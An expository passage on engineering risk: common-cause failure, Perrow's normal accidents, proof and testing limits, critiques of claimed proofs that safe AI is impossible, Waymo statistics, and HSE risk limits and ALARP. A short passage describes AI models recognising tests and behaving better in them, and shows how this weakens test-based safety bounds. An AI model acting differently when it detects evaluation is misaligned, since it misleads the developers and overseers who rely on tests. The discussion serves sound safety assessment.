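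The curves nearly match for ordinary weak beams but differ by a factor of 16 for very weak ones. Hansson notes that experimental data are often not enough to tell such curves apart.

Some failures have no curve because nobody understands their mechanism. NASA knew for two decades that foam broke off the Space Shuttle's external tank during launch. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, report that engineers still did not fully understand why, and that every attempt to fix the problem had failed.

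People also change their behaviour when they feel protected. Drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, which offsets some of the added safety. Designers can't reliably predict such reactions to a product nobody has used yet.

A design mistake can defeat a system even when every part works as intended. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical units for measuring its movements, one active and one on standby. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket's first flight to software kept from Ariane 4. One routine served no purpose after lift-off but kept running, and on Ariane 5's trajectory it produced a number too large for the program to convert. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed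 the other three could not grow too large. Both units shut down almost simultaneously about 37 seconds into the launch, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The shutdown was itself a safety measure. Its designers intended it for random hardware faults, where switching to the standby unit makes sense, but here it turned off two healthy units. Similarly, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

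Refusing to build anything carries risks too. Dulac and colleagues point out that if engineers had to resolve every uncertainty before using a system, most high-risk systems would have to close, and society would lose the important functions they provide.

### Barriers that fail together

Designers often put several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail at once is

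0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and each barrier fails for reasons of its own with a probability of 0.0095. The total is

0.0005 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.000501

This is about 5 in 10,000, roughly 500 times the first figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly reduce the risk. Halving the shared fraction would halve it.

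Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. The two Ariane units are an extreme case because they ran the same software, so any mistake in it affected both. In the emergency department, the X-ray program, a nurse's rounds and a limit on waiting times could all fail on a very crowded night, even though they may look like three separate protections.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, estimate that for one kind of failure in motor-driven pumps at US nuclear power plants, the chance that a failure in a pair disables both pumps is about 1.1%. The chance rises to about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature. Plants have become much better at avoiding these events, which fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. But the improvement leaves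 analysts with less data for estimating how often failures are shared.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems accidents are inevitable, or "normal". He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. It rests on two properties:

- *Interactive complexity*: parts of the system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand.
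- *Tight coupling*: a change in one part quickly affects many others, which leaves little time to intervene.

In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators work out what is happening. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argues that adding safety devices does not solve the problem, because each one makes the system more complex. He later asked whether some industrial systems have so much potential for catastrophe that they should not be allowed to exist.

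Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* disagreed with Perrow. They pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which handle dangerous operations with few accidents, and credited this record to practices such as learning from near misses. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009), Perrow answered that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows these practices.

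Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow about the examples. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited contact between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. Its safety record is therefore weak evidence about tightly coupled systems.

They object that Perrow considers only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary complexity, loosen the coupling, or shape electrical connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong one. These measures often make a system simpler. Designers choose tight coupling because it tends to be more efficient, so they can usually give up some efficiency for safety.

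Air traffic control is good evidence for this reply, because its designers changed one of the properties Perrow blames. The word "inevitable" also covers accidents with very different frequencies. An accident with a 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance within a century is 1%. Both accidents are practically certain if the system runs long enough, but a society could reasonably accept the rarer one and reject the other. Perrow's question remains serious for systems in which even one accident would be intolerable.

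### When the risk calculation is wrong

Suppose experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the experts' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the result is

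P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the argument.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. Some serious flaws never lead to a retraction. An argument can also fail in several places. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for example, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model that includes the right bodies, and correct arithmetic. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

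The other one-in-a-thousand figure, the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to support, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, but it matters just as much. If that risk were only one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, close to what the experts calculated. The formula therefore shows that an estimate far below the chance of a mistake is not informative by itself, not that every tiny estimate is a thousand times too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to a talk on the safety of physics experiments in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

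When a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it, whereas a mistake in a moderate estimate might just as well have made the risk look too high. A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If it is also as likely to be flawed as the first, then with the original numbers both would fail together once in a million times, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion. If both arguments rely on the same theory, they can fail for the same reason, just as barriers can.

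Hansson applies similar reasoning to ships. The Titanic's builders thought its watertight compartments made it unsinkable, and the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a new ship whose designers calculate that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He would still install them, because the calculation might be wrong.

### What a formal proof covers

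*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. A programmer might prove that a lift's control program never sends the command to move while the door sensor reports an open door. The proof can cover every possible sequence of button presses, including ones nobody would think to test.

The programmer has proved a property of a model of the lift. The proof assumes that the sensor works, the processor carries out instructions correctly and the motor moves only on command. It also covers only the stated property, so a lift that satisfies it could still trap people between floors during a fire.

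The Ariane 5 accident shows that a system can meet its specification and still fail. The supplier of the measuring units followed a specification that left out the new rocket's trajectory and required the processor to stop after any error such as a number growing too large. Proving that the software met this specification would not have prevented the accident. Engineers would have found the problem if they had tried to prove that no number could grow too large on Ariane 5's actual trajectory, but somebody first had to ask for that proof.

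Proofs are harder to obtain for programs that learn from examples. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write down exactly what the program should do, and without a precise requirement there is nothing definite to prove. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adds that existing methods could handle only networks with few neurons or changes to few inputs, and that many learning systems work in surroundings nobody can fully describe, such as city traffic.

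Developers can prove some narrower properties. For one chest X-ray, they might prove that changing the brightness of every point by up to 1% would not alter the program's decision. This would not prove that the decision was right, or anything about the next patient's image. Bensalem and colleagues recommend aiming instead for statistical guarantees, which put a limit on how often a system fails.

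### Two claimed proofs that safe AI is impossible

Some writers go further and claim that safe AI is mathematically impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". It describes an AI system as a *policy*, a rule that assigns an output to every input. A policy is perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output.

The central theorem is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, one counterexample is enough to show quickly that the answer is no. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most computer scientists believe no method can solve every case of them quickly.

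To prove the theorem, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables, each either true or false, and constructs a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of inputs. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, so the theorem holds for perfect safety.

Yao also applies the proof to realistic targets, such as one error in a billion, but it covers only tolerances below 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of variables. With 29 variables, this limit is about 1.9 in a billion, so the proof covers the target, but a computer could try all 537 million combinations. With 30 variables, the limit falls below one in a billion, and with 1,000 it is about 10⁻³⁰¹. As systems become more complex, the proof therefore covers smaller and smaller tolerances, whereas Yao's argument needs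 it to keep covering one in a billion. Getting an exact answer at larger tolerances may also be hard, but this proof does not show that.

Even for perfect safety, the theorem applies to methods that must work for every possible policy, so a particular policy can still be easy to check. Suppose a huge neural network chooses a warehouse robot's speed, and a simple, separate circuit caps it at walking pace. Engineers can verify the cap without analysing the network. A policy can also be safe but hard to check. If Yao's construction starts from a formula that is always true, the resulting policy is perfectly safe, even if confirming this would take longer than the age of the universe.

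Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice, and replies that a powerful system with the wrong goals would search for the rare inputs that let it cause harm. This is a good reason to worry about the worst *input* to a given system. But the theorem is about the worst *policy* a checker might face, and engineers have some choice about which policy to build. The theorem also does not show that a system will have the wrong goals.

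Yao also claims in a theorem that networks that stay safe under small changes to their inputs have *measure zero* among all possible networks, so randomly chosen parameters would have no chance of producing one. The proof gives each network a safety margin, which must be at least ε, and assumes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change to a safe network's parameters can make it unsafe. But if the required margin is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, a small enough change might reduce it only to 0.299. Any sufficiently small change leaves such a network safe, so the proof fails. In the paper's own simulation, which uses a looser definition of safety, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the threshold. Such policies are rare in a random sample, but developers train their systems rather than picking them at random.

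The paper also calculates how rare safe policies are, assuming that only one behaviour is safe. Four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output allow 65,536 possible policies, so only one in 65,536 would be safe. But if just one of the 16 input combinations required a particular answer and either answer was harmless for the rest, half of the policies would be safe.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) starts from the fact that neural networks are *universal approximators*, which means that with enough neurons they can imitate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Its main theorem states that any universal approximator good enough for real tasks must have catastrophic failures. Another theorem states that the share of possible inputs that are safe shrinks exponentially as a network grows.

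"Catastrophe" here is a term from the mathematics of sudden changes for a point where a function's behaviour changes abruptly. The definition does not refer to injury or damage. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Yao counts the boundary between the two as catastrophic, although the output does not jump there. An input of −0.01 gives 0, and an input of 0.01 gives 0.01.

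The paper uses "safe" in a sense far from the ordinary one. In one example, Yao calculates that the largest safe network has a complexity of 0.000028, measured in neurons or parameters. By that limit, a single neuron that speeds up a fan as a room gets warmer would be about 36,000 times too complex, even though the worst it could do is run the fan at the wrong speed.

The argument from universal approximation has another gap, because a type of model can imitate badly behaved functions without every useful model of that type doing so. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function over a limited range, but the polynomial y = 2x never changes suddenly.

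Yao makes a stronger case with *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered almost imperceptibly to make a network give a wrong answer. Many networks are vulnerable to them, and a designer who expects attackers needs to guard against them. But Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, and a wrong answer may do no harm, for instance if a nurse notices the missed pneumonia in time.

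## Why testing cannot show that a risk is close to zero

Suppose the X-ray program flags all 300 pneumonia patients in a hospital's test. The program may never miss a patient, but one that misses 1 patient in 200 would still have a 22% chance of flagging all 300. The hospital can therefore rule out only miss rates high enough to make a perfect result very unlikely.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any failure rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

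(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. For 300 patients, the bound is 1%. This means that a program with a miss rate above 1% would have failed the test at least 95% of the time, not that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need 3,000 pneumonia patients and no misses. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

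Targets for critical systems are often far lower. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a limit that reflects a judgment about tolerable risk. Under the rule, showing that a design meets this limit would take 3/10⁻⁹, or three billion, hours without a failure, about 340,000 years for one unit. To show that a car causes no more than one death per 100 million miles, its maker would need 300 million miles of driving without a death.

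### Why longer testing and debugging fall short

Two papers from 1993 showed how serious this problem is for software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the term *ultrareliability* for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. It considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

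Even if developers fix the bugs they find and extrapolate from the improvement, testing to the flight target can take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after testers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Testing is more practical for a system that rarely has to act. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. A flight-control computer lacks this advantage because it handles ten or more inputs every second.

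Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what someone with no other information should expect after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure and there is no other evidence about its reliability, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is 50%. Testers who want the same chance of a billion hours without failure must already have observed a billion.

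Debugging gives diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. In one command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose only 3.6-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

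A company's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a development method has met its target all n times it was used, and there is no other evidence about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will meet the target next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product will miss the target.

In their later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) keep the basic conclusion but deny that any single numerical limit applies to all systems. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results detects every failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical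 testing of software, recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before sale.

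### What driverless cars have shown by 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in five US metropolitan areas, have since covered nearly that first distance. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table gives the crash counts implied by its published comparison with human drivers. The intervals treat the number of crashes expected of human drivers as exact.

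| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Driverless cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. A large improvement takes much less driving to detect than the 20% improvement Kalra and Paddock considered. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious crashes from an earlier period and judged that the crash most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of the driving software.

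The comparison group is the average human driver of a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where the taxis drive most. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver. To make that comparison, researchers would need to know how many miles such people drive, and nobody records this.

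Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. That estimate is uncertain, so the last interval in the table is somewhat too narrow. The company does not make this correction for the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. It does not adjust for the time of day either, and its cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

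Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if the taxis had been involved in no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that the two rise and fall together.

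Results for a single city or type of crash can be just as uncertain. The taxis had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as them would have had a 15% chance of having none. Across all cities, the taxis had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

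### How evidence from the design shortens testing

The rule of three leaves out what engineers know about a system before they test it. *Bayesian inference* includes that knowledge in a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which the assessor updates after seeing the test results. But a full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. If the test produces few or no failures, details that the assessor made up can determine the conclusion.

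In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this level." The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

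Let p be the death rate per mile that the assessor wants to rule out exceeding, ε the much lower rate the engineers aimed for, and θ the assessor's initial confidence that they achieved it. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε, and 1 − θ to a rate just above p. A car with a rate of ε gets through n miles without a death with probability e^(−εn), and the worse car does so with probability e^(−pn). The odds that the car meets the requirement are therefore

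θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Suppose p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and θ is 90%. The initial odds are then 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If θ is 10%, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles, far more than the first figure and far less than the second.

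Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the assessor's starting belief, which therefore needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. An assessor may even have grounds to think that some very simple programs have no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this could be true of a machine-learning model in real use, because people find failures in such models too easily.

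The method also cannot justify a claim stronger than the engineers' goal, however long the test lasts. A single death weakens the case for safety considerably, because it would be very unlikely if the car were as safe as the assessor believed. With one death and θ at 90%, it takes 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely needs only 1.15 billion.

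### Why linked tests mislead

Both the rule of three and the calculation for cars assume that each trial is independent of the others. If an X-ray program fails only on images from one machine, and testers try it on 10,000 images from another, every test will pass. Testing 10,000 more images from that second machine would not reveal the problem.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what happens when an assessor is not sure that the tests are independent. In the extreme case, the first result determines all the others. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many tests are run.

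*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao's companion paper (2022), describes an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses and must show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Suppose this assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are correlated. The table shows the lowest confidence in the 1-in-10,000 claim that is consistent with these beliefs after a run of tests without a failure.

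| Tests without a failure | Tests certainly independent | 5% chance that tests are linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Confidence eventually falls because a long record without failures becomes implausible. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent tests. If the testers record no failures, the more likely explanation is that the tests are too easy or that the testers are overlooking failures. The calculation uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the assessor's statements, so a real assessor may have good reasons to remain more confident.

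If the assessor thinks the system may have no faults, a long clean record no longer destroys confidence, because a perfect system would produce one too. But the record cannot distinguish a perfect system from an imperfect one whose test results are linked. If the assessor assigns a 70% chance to perfection and a 5% chance to linked tests, the lowest justified confidence levels off at about 93%. Salako and Zhao also found that a few scattered failures can leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence that the tests do not all pass or fail together.

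### When test results do not carry over to use

A test measures one version of a system under particular conditions. Developers of self-driving cars keep updating their software, so a fleet's total mileage usually combines the records of several versions. Most updates are probably improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. An assessor who wants to rely only on failure data therefore has to observe each new version for a long time.

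Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after a change. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles without a death and the company then updates its software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the original test. The same figures apply if the company keeps the same software but moves the car to a new city.

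Attackers make the problem worse because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose a door lock opens for one wrong code in a billion. A tester who tries a million random codes has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. But a burglar who learns a wrong code that works can open the door every time, so the failure rate in the test does not predict the burglar's success rate.

Some systems also behave differently during a test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. AI models can also behave differently in tests, without anyone programming them to. Language models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test, and a model that can recognize a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

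Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 tests. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of harmful behaviour at 0.1%. But if the model recognised 99% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 30 were informative about ordinary use, and the bound for ordinary use is about 10%. The developers may not know which 30 those were, or that there were so few. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without making the developers any better informed about situations the model does not recognise as tests. They could make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or monitor the model after release, as Waymo counts its cars' crashes on public roads.

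## How a tolerable level of risk is set

A hospital whose tests rule out a miss rate above 1% still has to decide whether 1% is low enough. Regulators, courts and companies have several methods for deciding such questions and often combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Value judgment inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | An estimate of the risk to a person or group | Permission or refusal | How much risk one person may impose on another, whatever the benefit |
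| Comparison | Risks that people already live with | A limit for a new risk | Whether people really accepted the old risks, and whether the new one is similar |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Money values for costs and harms | A list of measures worth paying for | The price of a life, and whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss |
| ALARP | The same, plus a factor that favours safety | A list of measures someone must take | How far the cost of a measure may exceed its benefit |
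| Zero as an aim | Records of deaths and serious injuries | A duty to keep improving | That no number of deaths is satisfactory |

### Fixed limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper limit for a worker at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public, who did not choose the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Risks above these limits are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases such as rescue work. Risks below 1 in a million per year are "broadly acceptable". A risk between the upper limit and 1 in a million is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change these principles.

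A worker who spent 40 years at the upper limit for workers would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. The stricter limit for the public makes sense if consent and benefit matter. Workers at a chemical plant earn wages and can in principle leave, while a family next door may gain nothing from the plant. The argument is weaker in a town where the plant is the only large employer.

HSE observes that the limits "rarely bite", partly because they reflect the activities hardest to control. In 1999–2000, for example, the yearly death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438. A low average can also hide a risk that people object to. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because they put their tenants at greater risk.

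A limit also needs rules about whose risk counts and how dangers are grouped. An employer could keep every worker's risk low by regularly replacing the workforce, without preventing any deaths. HSE avoids this by calculating the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If they had split the dangers into ten categories and kept 30 in a million for each, they would have tripled the total risk they allowed.

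HSE has a separate limit for disasters. An accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE argues that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A disaster can also destroy public trust in the authorities. But ten deaths in separate accidents are as great a loss of life as ten deaths in one, and money spent on preventing one large accident might have prevented more deaths elsewhere.

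The limit depends heavily on how strong this aversion is. If only the expected number of deaths mattered, the equivalent limit for 500 deaths would be 1 in 50,000 a year. If the limit instead fell with the square of the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 500,000 a year. Limits vary even more between countries and industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

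### Comparison with existing risks

Many risk limits started as comparisons. The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is based on the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million hours. Failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them. The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft, and it depends on the assumed round number of 100.

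The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals explicitly compare the risk from a nuclear plant with other risks. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. A 1983 version counted people within one mile for the first goal and within 50 miles for the second, according to Koessler and colleagues. A wider circle lowers the average risk because it includes more people who live far from the plant.

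HSE supports its one-in-a-million figure by comparing it with the total risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. It adds that electricity carries a risk of about one in a million but saves many more lives than it takes. Such comparisons help people judge how large a risk is, but do not show that they should accept it. For example, a driver chooses to drive and benefits from the journey, while people living near a plant may not have chosen its risk or benefit from it. People may also put up with an existing risk only because nobody has offered them a safer alternative.

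Regulators also copy one another. Koessler and colleagues suggest this may be why so many use one in a million as a limit for individual risk. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, wanted a more open process. In his 1986 report, he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

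### Working out what is reasonably practicable

The rule that a risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, is central to British safety law. The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Under the Court of Appeal's judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner could decline to take a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", so the test favours safety in doubtful cases.

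In a worked example from HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Its estimated probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has a lifetime of 25 years. A worker who would certainly die in the explosion therefore has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from it, which is in the middle region, so ALARP applies. The benefit of removing the danger is the number of people who would suffer each harm, times the 2003 value of preventing that harm, times the yearly probability (0.00001), times the plant's lifetime (25 years).

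| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

Suppose the company could remove the danger with a new pressure-relief system costing £60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system because it costs 6.5 times as much as the benefit is worth. Under ALARP, the company first multiplies the benefit by a *disproportion factor*. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case and expects the company to justify a lower one. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, so it should install the system. Without the system, explosions would cause an average of 0.005 deaths over the plant's lifetime, so the company would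 be paying £12 million per death prevented.

If the system cost £150,000, or 16 times the benefit, the company could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. But HSE warns that estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely as the analysts estimated, the ratio would be only 5.4, so a refusal based on such a narrow margin would not be convincing.

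No court has defined "gross". HSE says its nuclear inspectors start from figures it proposed at the Sizewell B inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. If the factor for the chemical plant were 3, the company could refuse the £60,000 system. The decision depends as much on this factor, which nobody can measure, as on any engineering estimate.

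The company cannot use a shortage of money as an excuse, because HSE wants the same rules for rich and poor firms. It also cannot use a calculation to justify evidently poor engineering, or to depart from established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. In most cases, inspectors compare a company's precautions with good practice without calculating anything. If the risk is above the upper limit, the company has to reduce it "almost irrespective of cost", in the words of HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major chemical hazards.

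ALARP can protect people unequally. Adding a safety device to an old plant often costs more than designing it into a new one, so an old plant may meet the test with a higher risk. A precaution can also move risk from one group to another. Builders attach platforms to scaffolding to protect people in the street from falling objects, but scaffolders have to work at height to install them. HSE requires the builder to reduce both risks, and to leave the platforms out if they would still cause more danger than they prevent.

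Koessler and colleagues cite critics who call ALARP vague and argue that it discourages innovation. ALARP is less predictable than a fixed limit, but a fixed limit gives a company no reason to improve once it has complied, even if the next improvement is cheap.

### The price of a life

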